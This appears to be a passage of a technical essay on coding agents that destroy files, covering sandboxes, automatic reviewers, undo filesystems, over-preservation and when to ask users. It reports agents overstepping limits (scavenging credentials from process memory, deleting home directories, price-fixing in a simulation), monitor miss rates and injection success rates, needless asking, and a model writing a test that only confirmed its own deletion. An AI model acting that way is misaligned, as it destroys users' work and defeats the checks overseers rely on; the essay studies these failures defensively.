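An agent that takes "Keep going until the task is complete" literally will probably look for a way around a missing machine or a rejected login, because the instruction makes no exception for either. Developers who want long unattended runs can still ask for persistence, but they should state its limits. For instance, they could write that if a named target doesn't exist, the agent should report this, leave similar targets alone and continue with the rest of the job. This gives the agent another way to make progress when it would otherwise improvise.

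### When the model represents an act as wrong

Anthropic has looked inside its own models and found evidence against a common explanation for these accidents, which is that the model doesn't know any better. If that explanation were complete, developers could mostly fix the problem by building more knowledgeable models.

Anthropic repeated its resampling test on Mythos 5, letting the model take up to eight further actions in each destructive Claude Code session. Mythos 5 was about as destructive as Mythos Preview, but its actions tended to have a larger impact and more often bypassed safeguards. Anthropic calls this an apparent regression but says destructive behavior remains rare in absolute terms, with 1–2% of sessions flagged. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, so greater capability alone did not make it more careful.

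According to Anthropic, the model's internal activity also indicates that it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it carries them out. In one session described in the Mythos Preview system card, a user asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the signing credentials were missing. When the model reported this, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then searched the computer for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Anthropic broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to particular concepts. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. A feature for security risks became active at the start of the search and grew stronger as the model scanned the memory. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback were also active.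 Anthropic speculates that the drive to accomplish the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

"Aware" may be too strong a word for some of these findings. A feature for risky code could activate because the code is risky, even if the model doesn't treat the act as forbidden. In the credentials case, Anthropic says it found no clear evidence that the model represented its actions as explicitly wrong, only evidence that it represented them as something that might be unsafe or cross boundaries. The detailed studies also used early versions of Mythos Preview, which misbehaved more than the final version.

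Outside testers found plainer evidence that a model can make a correct judgment in its written reasoning and then act against it. Andon Labs had the model run a simulated vending business in competition with other agents. According to Anthropic's account of the test, the model wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," and then did it. No data was at stake, and the model may have cared less because it recognized the simulation. In CAVE-BENCH, Claude Opus 5 likewise cited the evidence for keeping its work and then damaged it.

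Ignorance still accounts for many accidents. The agent that gave Prisma a production address for its disposable database apparently didn't know what the command would do there, and the one that emptied two repositories didn't take into account that its clone was shallow. Agents can avoid such accidents by checking the target or the list of changes before acting. If a model already represents the act as dangerous and goes ahead anyway, checking won't help, and another warning that deletion is risky probably adds little. Training that rewards stopping seems more promising in those cases.

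Strengthening a model's internal representation of danger can make it more careful, but it can also increase misbehavior. When Anthropic amplified the feature for unsafe and risky code during the credentials session, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced searches of the memory, apparently because the model no longer considered searching it. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehavior more frequent, and only stronger amplification led to refusal. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the act and the sense that it is bad. If written warnings work in a similar way, mentioning a dangerous command in a rule could sometimes make the model more likely to use it, although nobody appears to have tested this for deletion.

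These features could also help developers find where training teaches bad behavior. Anthropic found the emptied files by scanning training sessions for unusually strong activity in features linked to deception, unsafe behavior and similar concepts. It sometimes fixed the training problems it found, but it never rewarded or penalized the model for the features themselves. That restraint is sensible because a model penalized for these features might learn to suppress them and keep deleting files.

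## Sandboxes, approval gates and undo

The harness can stop a deletion even when the model attempts it. Harness makers combine several layers of protection that each check something different, so a command that gets past one may fail at the next.

### One command on its way to the disk

Suppose an agent has finished some tests and tries to remove its temporary folder. It requests `rm -rf "$HOME"`, wrongly assuming that `HOME` still holds the temporary path, much as GPT-5.6 did in July 2026. The user's home directory is `/Users/ana`, and the project is in `/Users/ana/project`.

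| Layer | What it checks | How it could prevent the loss | How Ana could still lose files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | The command's text | A rule forbids `rm -rf` | The line is inside a script, and the rule covers only the script's name |
| Automatic reviewer | The text, Ana's request and the agent's earlier commands | Nobody asked for the deletion of a home directory | The reviewer also assumes that `HOME` holds the temporary path |
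| Human approval | The text shown in a prompt | Ana notices `HOME` and refuses | Ana approves without reading closely |
| Sandbox | The location of each file | The operating system refuses to delete files outside the project | The project's own files are inside the boundary |
| Scoped credentials | The account or token behind the request | The agent has its own account, which can't change Ana's files | The agent runs under Ana's account, as local agents normally do |
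| Snapshot | Nothing beforehand | Ana restores her files afterward | The snapshot is old, or the command deleted it too |

The sandbox would only partly protect Ana. When the operating system refuses to delete a file, `rm -rf` moves on to the next one, and it is allowed to delete the files in `/Users/ana/project`. Ana would keep her photos but lose her uncommitted work.

Scoped credentials matter most for data on other machines, which a local sandbox can protect only by cutting off network access. PocketOS lost a storage volume because its agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026), OpenAI's toolkit for building agents keeps credentials outside the environment where model-written code runs, so no stray tokens are available there.

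### Where the layers leak

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 public reports it examined. In 77 of them, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could still run `rm`.

Harness makers try to close this gap with filters that compare each command with a list of patterns. These lists are long (Codex had 120 rules in 4,700 lines of code when the researchers examined it), but filters still failed in 52 reports. To forbid deletion, a filter would have to recognize `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to do the same thing. Permissive rules can also allow too much. Many Claude Code users have approved every command that starts with `python`, which Anthropic considers practically the same as approving everything.

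An automatic reviewer can interpret a command in context, but it normally judges one step at a time. A harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look reasonable, as when Claude Code emptied two repositories with a revert, a commit and a push. Anthropic gives its classifier the earlier commands but withholds their output, where an attacker could hide instructions, and the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision. As a result, if an agent asks to delete `job-123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

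Sandboxes, by contrast, often block legitimate work such as test suites and builds. In 41 reports the sandbox was a poor fit for the task. When the sandbox makes a command fail, some harnesses offer to rerun it without the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off altogether.

### Current defaults in Codex and Claude Code

Codex relies mainly on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, while a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. According to OpenAI, the limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so a package manager or test runner can't write outside the sandbox.

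According to *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), commands can currently read widely but can write only in the workspace, except in the `.git` folder, which is read-only. This protects the commits and logs needed for recovery. It should also make `git reset --hard` fail inside the sandbox, since it has to write to `.git`. But `rm` can still delete uncommitted files.

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that Codex users on Windows had no sandbox in September 2025, so they had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or let every command run without approval.

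In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex, in which a second agent decides whether a command may cross the sandbox boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Without Auto-review, Codex would have stopped to ask the user about each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

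Claude Code relies mainly on its reviewer, and its sandbox was optional when the filesystem researchers compared harnesses. In auto mode, read-only tools and file edits inside the project run without review, while shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier. Broad permissions granted earlier, such as the one for `python`, don't apply in this mode. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Anthropic at first left auto mode optional for enterprise customers, and in October 2026 announced it as the default for most of its other Claude apps.

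Neither design requires review when an agent uses the editing tool to overwrite an uncommitted file in the project.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, a design that accepts more missed actions in exchange for fewer wrong blocks. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking. By itself, it missed 6.6% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's test set and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags. Adding it cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In a session with 200 harmless tool calls, the two stages together would block about one call, compared with 17 for the first stage alone.

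Published miss rates for the full classifier depend heavily on the test. One of the highest comes from an outside experiment that deliberately placed things the agent was allowed to touch beside similar things it wasn't. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes the experiment.

| Test | Unwanted actions that the classifier let through |
|---|---|
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | 17% |
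| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 prompts with a planted dangerous command | 11% |
| 142 unauthorized actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from a harder test, because many of the forbidden targets looked much like permitted ones. The published counts also imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, presumably because most of them were file edits inside the project. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. This test used an older version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since given it more context, such as the output of `git status` before a command that could discard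 uncommitted work.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so adding a person to review what it let through would have helped very little. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone with years of files at stake might read more carefully. A blatantly dangerous command is also easier for a classifier to catch than an overeager one that resembles what the user asked for. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

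Tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs give a rough estimate of how many attacks Codex's Auto-review stops. Attackers' hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.0% of attempts when it had full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have succeeded without it. The attacks aimed at theft and fraud, so the share for accidental deletions could be quite different. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

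### A filesystem that holds changes back

All these gates depend on predicting what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the real files. It lets the command run and shows its effects before they become permanent.

1. The harness runs each command inside YoloFS. If the command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store. If it deletes one, YoloFS marks the file as absent in the agent's view. The real files don't change.
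2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can do neither.

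Undo can't help when a program reads a secret, so YoloFS also has permissions for particular paths. If a command tries to read a private key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. The answer can become a lasting rule that applies to any command that later tries to read the file. For `rm -rf "$HOME"`, such a prompt would name the actual folder instead of the variable.

The researchers tested YoloFS with 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, secretly destroyed files. In some, the agent could have read the destructive script beforehand. In others, the destructive code was several scripts deep or inside a compiled program.

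| Where the destructive step was | Tasks | Agent noticed and undid it | Agent accepted it, but the user could still reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| In a script that a build file calls | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Behind three or more such steps | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| In a compiled program | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Hiding the step better made little difference, because the agent was looking at the result. The agent missed the damage when it seemed to fit the task. In one case, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal deployment.

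Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the destructive command in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked in all 11 because its sandbox interfered with the command, but its prompts showed only the command, not the damage it would do. The YoloFS runs also used Claude Code with the same Sonnet 4.6 model and no extra instructions to look for damage, so the improvement came from better information and the ability to undo changes. The test had only 11 tasks, and the projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made a suspicious deletion easy to spot. In a large project, a build can change thousands of files, and both the agent and the user may skim the list of changes.

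On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task. Without YoloFS, Claude Code succeeded 98% of the time with 0.9 interruptions per task, and Codex succeeded 100% of the time with 0.4. The interruption counts exclude the final review. For a task with a single file operation, that review would cancel out the reduction in interruptions, but in a long session one review can replace dozens of prompts.

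YoloFS runs only on Linux and covers only changes made through it. If an agent sends a deletion to a database server that was already running, the server writes to the real disk, and YoloFS cannot hold back the deletion.

### Checkpoints and effects outside the machine

Many coding tools have a simpler form of undo, in which they save checkpoints as the agent works and the user can return the files to an earlier one. An earlier version of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compared six tools. In Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot, checkpoints covered only changes the agent made with built-in editing tools. OpenCode and Gemini CLI kept a hidden Git copy of the project, and Codex had no checkpoints.

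Checkpoints that cover only edits made with built-in tools leave a serious gap, because shell commands caused 65% of the damage in the public reports. They let a user undo an unwanted edit but not an `rm`. A hidden Git copy can restore files that a shell command deleted, though it probably shares Git's usual gaps, such as ignored files and anything outside the project.

Restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email or reverse a call to another company's server. If an agent sends a customer a wrong invoice and the user then restores the checkpoint, the invoice file disappears from the project but the customer still has it. The user may be worse off, because the restored folder contains no trace of what was sent. The nearest equivalent to a snapshot is to delay the effect. An agent can save an email as a draft or put a payment in a queue so that a person can reject it first, as YoloFS allows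 for file changes. If a service doesn't allow a delay, an approval gate is the last protection.

### OpenAI's fixes after the home-directory deletions

OpenAI responded most directly in a July post by Thibault Sottiaux. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes him as saying that the system should not accidentally delete files, even with full access and no safeguards. He promised an updated developer message (standing instructions to the model), efforts to steer more users to safer permission modes, and more safeguards in the harness. A detailed post-mortem was to follow.

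The measures OpenAI had taken by August are known mainly from secondhand reports. Besides the instruction not to reuse system variables, Daily News lists stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands and further reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behavior. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relaying The Decoder, says the automatic check verifies the target of any deletion command before it runs.

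"Any" is probably too strong, because a harness can verify the target of `rm -rf "$HOME"` by expanding the variable first, but can't easily verify the target of a deletion inside a Python program. The combination still makes sense because the instruction could take effect at once, the check doesn't depend on the model following the instruction, and the training should carry over to other harnesses. Neither report gives a failure rate after the fixes, so their effect is unknown.

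### Containment and judgment

Vaughan argues that the July deletions prove the sandbox was never optional, since none of the reported ones happened behind the sandbox or approval gates. The cases partly support him. A sandbox would have saved most of Matt Shumer's files, and one with network access off would have kept Bruno Lemos's tests from reaching a production database on another machine. The filesystem researchers go further, arguing that natural-language instructions can't reliably prevent harm, so control has to come from below the model. Containment also works the same way no matter how many tasks the agent has run.

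Someone has to set a sandbox's boundary in advance, and nobody can foresee everything an agent will need. Policies that were too loose or too strict for the task played a part in 130 of the 290 reports. The agent must also be able to change files inside the boundary to do its work. Bolin accepts that harm inside the Codex sandbox remains possible and that training has to address what the sandbox doesn't prevent. Even YoloFS relied on the agent's judgment, because its snapshots helped only when the agent recognized that something was wrong.

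An agent rarely has a good reason to delete anything outside its workspace, so containment should be the main safeguard there. Inside the workspace, undo can provide much of the protection, and judgment matters most for files without a copy and for actions with effects beyond the machine.

| | Trained caution | Written rules | Harness gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Situations similar to those in training, in any harness, including some that nobody wrote a rule for | Mistakes that the rule's author had in mind | Actions that cross a boundary or match a check, whatever the model intended |
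| What it misses | Unfamiliar situations, and cases where the model recognizes the danger and continues | Cases outside the wording, and rules that the model ignores or the harness drops | Damage inside the boundary, effects hidden in scripts, and the reviewer's own errors |
| Cost to the user | Some unnecessary questions | Time to write and update the rules | Setup, interruptions, and blocked legitimate work |
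| If it is switched off | Users can't switch it off, but they can lose it by changing models | The model falls back on its training | Nothing stands between a mistaken command and the files |

The last row matters because people switch gates off. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

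## What too much preservation costs

People often switch protections off because caution takes time. Keeping everything also causes less visible problems, such as leftover code that someone has to read and personal data that the law requires a company to erase, so the default needs limits.

### Clutter in code

Suppose an agent replaces a function in a program. To be safe, it might keep the old function under another name, save a copy of the file as `billing_old.py`, and add a compatibility layer, which forwards calls from the old function to the new one. A library that strangers use may need that layer. In a private program that calls the function in three places, the agent could have updated those calls instead. The saved copy is useless if Git already has the earlier version.

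Copies can also cause errors. Some web servers load every settings file in a folder, so a copy saved there as `site-backup.conf` takes effect alongside the original. If a folder holds `report.docx`, `report_backup.docx` and `report_backup2.docx`, a colleague may edit the wrong one. An agent should keep its copies outside the project, in one place, with dates in their names.

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents remove obsolete code. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects, put it back into the current versions, and kept 200 cases where this made tests fail. A complete cleanup removed 257 lines from about 16 files on average. GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, got all the tests to pass in only 23% of the tasks.

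When three of the models were asked only to repair the program, they removed 28 to 37 percentage points less of the old code, though their repair scores changed far less. The old code was causing the failures, so removing it was a proper part of the repair, even though nobody had asked for a deletion and leaving the code alone seemed to follow the default.

Encouraging agents to delete more freely would also cause problems. In 115 of the 791 runs where a working test could break, the agent broke at least one. Kimi K3 deleted a function that the program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only that the function was gone.

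*RepoClean* plants its obsolete code, but *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) describes a similar tendency in ordinary bug fixes, which it calls deletion avoidance. Models edited the right file for over 92% of the lines that needed removing, but deleted the exact line only 45% to 52% of the time. Adding deletion examples to a small model's training reduced the problem by 13.9 percentage points on a deletion test. Training that rewards models for leaving data alone could plausibly make deletion avoidance worse, although nobody appears to have tested this.

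People leave unneeded code behind too, and seem to do so about as much as agents. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) removed each block of a finished patch in turn and reran the tests to see whether it was needed. On one widely used benchmark, about 11% of the code blocks in agents' patches were unneeded, and 11 of 18 models left less unneeded code than the human developers. The developers did better than the agents on average under a stricter check, but that check used the developers' own patches as its reference, which favors them.

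The sources disagree about where the unneeded code comes from. *TRIM* (2026) attributes it to exploratory edits that agents leave in a patch, where they obscure the real fix. Goel and colleagues traced only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks to debugging steps and found that scratch scripts almost never survived in successful patches. Agents wrote most of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself, so deleting temporary files at the end wouldn't remove it.

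Duplicated code is another form of clutter. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents read 83.6% of the relevant existing code in the first turn of a long job but only 35.4% in the fifth, and often rewrote functions that the project already had. According to *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), agents produce more redundant code than people do, yet reviewers react less negatively to agents' proposals. Duplicates can therefore build up unnoticed, and a later bug fix may correct only one copy.

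### Storage bills and full disks

Storing one copy of a file costs almost nothing, but an agent can make many copies a day. If an agent copies a 50 GB database before each of 20 daily changes, it adds 1 TB a day, or 30 TB a month. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, each month's copies add $600 to the monthly bill until someone deletes them. I found no published measurements of what agents' copies cost in practice.

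Extra copies can fill a disk, which can do more damage than a large storage bill. For example, copying a 50 GB database onto a disk with 40 GB free fills the disk, and a live database on the same disk may then stop accepting changes. An agent should check the free space before making a large copy and set a deletion date for every copy.

Old Git branches take up almost no space. Their main cost is the time people spend working out whether anyone still needs them.

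### When keeping data is the harm

If a developer commits a password to Git, deleting it in a new commit leaves it in the history, where anyone with a copy of the repository can read it. The owner should first revoke the password, because nobody can be sure who has already copied it. Removing it from the history then means rewriting the commits that contain it, which requires the owner's permission. A backup branch, the usual precaution before a rebase, would keep the password in the repository, and pushing that branch would publish it again.

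Copying a settings file can leak passwords. Projects often keep them in a file called `.env` and tell Git to ignore that name. If an agent saves a copy as `.env.backup`, the rule for `.env` doesn't cover it, and `git add .` may include it in the next commit.

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organizations to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased on any of six grounds, such as when the organization no longer needs it. The organization must act without undue delay and normally has a month to respond.

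Suppose an agent has to erase a customer's record and exports it to a file first, in case of a mistake. The company tells the customer that the data is gone, but still has it in a file that nobody knows about. Copying rows into a new table before deleting them is a sensible precaution for many database changes, but here it would also leave the company holding data it said was gone.

Scheduled backups raise a similar problem. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's privacy authorities. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) covers a review of 764 organizations, in which half of the responding authorities raised concerns about erasing data from backups. The board accepts that altering a backup isn't always advisable. In that case, the organization should keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. A hidden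 export is worse than a scheduled backup because it has no expiry date and nobody will think to check it.

One organization in the review moves a person's data to a separate system that employees can't access, then permanently erases it a month later. Like soft deletion, this leaves time to reverse a mistake, but it sets a fixed deadline for erasure. It is less clear whether the law allows a delay this long, and the board is considering guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

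Company retention policies also limit how long data can be kept. If a company deletes job applications after six months, a copy that an agent makes in the fifth month will probably still exist after the original is deleted. The EDPB describes an organization that couldn't tell its retention periods apart and applied the longest one to everything. An agent that keeps whatever it is unsure about would make the same mistake.

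A legal hold is an instruction to preserve material that may be needed as evidence, and it suspends normal deletion, including scheduled purges. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims, but that exception doesn't justify keeping every customer's records because of one lawsuit. An agent usually can't tell from a file whether a hold covers it, so it should check the company's list of holds, or ask whoever manages them, before deleting business records in bulk.

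### The cost of asking

An agent interrupts the user each time it asks about one of these uncertainties, even if asking seems safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a user can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks before every command and file change.

People also stop reading an agent's questions when it asks too many. Anthropic reports that its paid testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful user would approve too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. Anthropic published these figures to support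 its move away from prompts.

Frequent questions can lead users to give broader permission than they should. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent asks before deleting a to-do file and the user replies, "Just handle it, don't ask." The agent then saves a note that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts. Because of that note, the agent could delete something far more valuable in a later session without asking.

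OpenAI's Confirmation Consent test covers needless questions. An agent fails a case if it asks for permission when it could already do the task and neither a policy nor an ambiguity requires it to wait. OpenAI treats this as a way of avoiding the task. It uses the test to check whether a monitor can recognize the behavior, mainly from the model's reasoning, so the score doesn't measure how often the model asks needlessly.

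*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often models get this wrong. Three computer science students judged when an agent should act in 156 short scenarios. The ten models tested held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where most students would have acted, and acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most would have held back. The students often disagreed, so some of these errors are differences of judgment.

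One pair of scenarios compares moving a generated thumbnail to the trash with deleting it permanently. Across all the pairs that varied reversibility, the models were rightly less likely to act when the action was irreversible, but the size of the drop varied widely between models, from 17 to 63 percentage points.

Every model also asked less often when it carried out tasks with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A model that asks too often in a questionnaire may therefore ask too rarely when it carries out tasks. Explicit rules helped with both errors. The three models tested with them decided correctly at least 97% of the time, and their few errors were needless questions prompted by details, such as legal holds, that were irrelevant under the rule.

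An agent that asks more questions isn't necessarily safer, because it may ask them at the wrong times. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some agents asked questions when nothing was unclear, yet still acted as often as usual when a tool had cut its output short.

### When a copy pays for itself

Suppose a backup takes 20 seconds and a wrong deletion costs 8 hours, or 28,800 seconds. If $p$ is the chance of an error, $c$ the time needed for the copy and $L$ the time lost without one, the copy saves time on average when

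$$p > \frac{c}{L} = \frac{20}{28{,}800} \approx 0.07\%$$

This is about one error in 1,440 deletions. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss.

| What an error would cost | Time lost | The copy pays if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding compiled files | 1 minute | 33% |
| Redoing a few edits | 30 minutes | 1.1% |
| Redoing a day's work | 8 hours | 0.07% |
| Redoing a month's work | 160 hours | 0.0035% |

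Copying before every action is still wasteful. If an agent makes 200 changes a day and each copy takes 20 seconds, copying takes 4,000 seconds a day. If one change in 10,000 causes an error that would waste 8 hours without a copy, the copies save only 576 seconds a day on average. But if all the risk comes from ten of the 200 changes, copying before only those ten takes 200 seconds and saves the same 576.

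Clutter adds to the time a copy takes. If someone later spends two minutes working out what the copy is for, it takes 140 seconds in total instead of 20, and it saves time on average only if the chance of an 8-hour loss is above about 0.5%. If only half of the agent's backups can be restored, that threshold doubles to about 1%.

The same calculation shows why it is usually better to make a copy, which works however tired the user is, than to ask a question. Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time. If the user always catches the mistake, asking is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds 0.4%. If the user catches it only 17% of the time, the rate at which testers refused, the threshold rises to about 2.5%. If the user catches it 5% of the time, the threshold reaches 8.3%. These figures are only illustrative.

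Averages are a poor guide when a loss would be permanent, because the user may be unable to recover from a single bad result. Nobody can replace a lost recording of a relative's voice, and a company that loses its customer records may not survive to benefit from the seconds it saved by skipping other copies. In such cases, the agent should make a copy even if an error seems very unlikely.

A privacy duty can make it wrong to copy a record before deleting it. If an unlawful copy takes a company 40 hours to find, erase and report, then $c$ is 144,020 seconds. For an 8-hour loss, the chance of error would have to exceed 500% to justify the copy, which is impossible. The agent should check carefully that it has the right record, then delete it without making a copy.

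### A graded rule

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The data is cheap to restore, and the task calls for the change | Act without asking |
| The change could lose data, and the agent may lawfully copy it | Make a copy, check it, and tell the user where it is and when to delete it |
| The loss would be permanent and large, and the user hasn't clearly authorized it | Ask one specific question and continue with other work |
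| Deletion is the task | Check the target and any legal hold, then delete promptly, including any copies the agent made |

When an agent asks for permission, the user should be able to answer fully with a plain "yes". In Pochampally's tests, the agent acted after a "yes" 97.5% of the time when it had simply asked for permission, but only 75% of the time when it had also asked for information in the same question.

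Some requests seem to fit several rows. If an authorized administrator asks an agent to erase the records of 300 former customers, the loss is permanent and large, but it is the purpose of the task. The agent should check for a legal hold, confirm that the selection contains the right 300 people, and delete them inside a database transaction so it can undo the deletion if the count is wrong. If the selection contains 3,000 people, the agent should stop and ask, because the administrator authorized deleting only 300.
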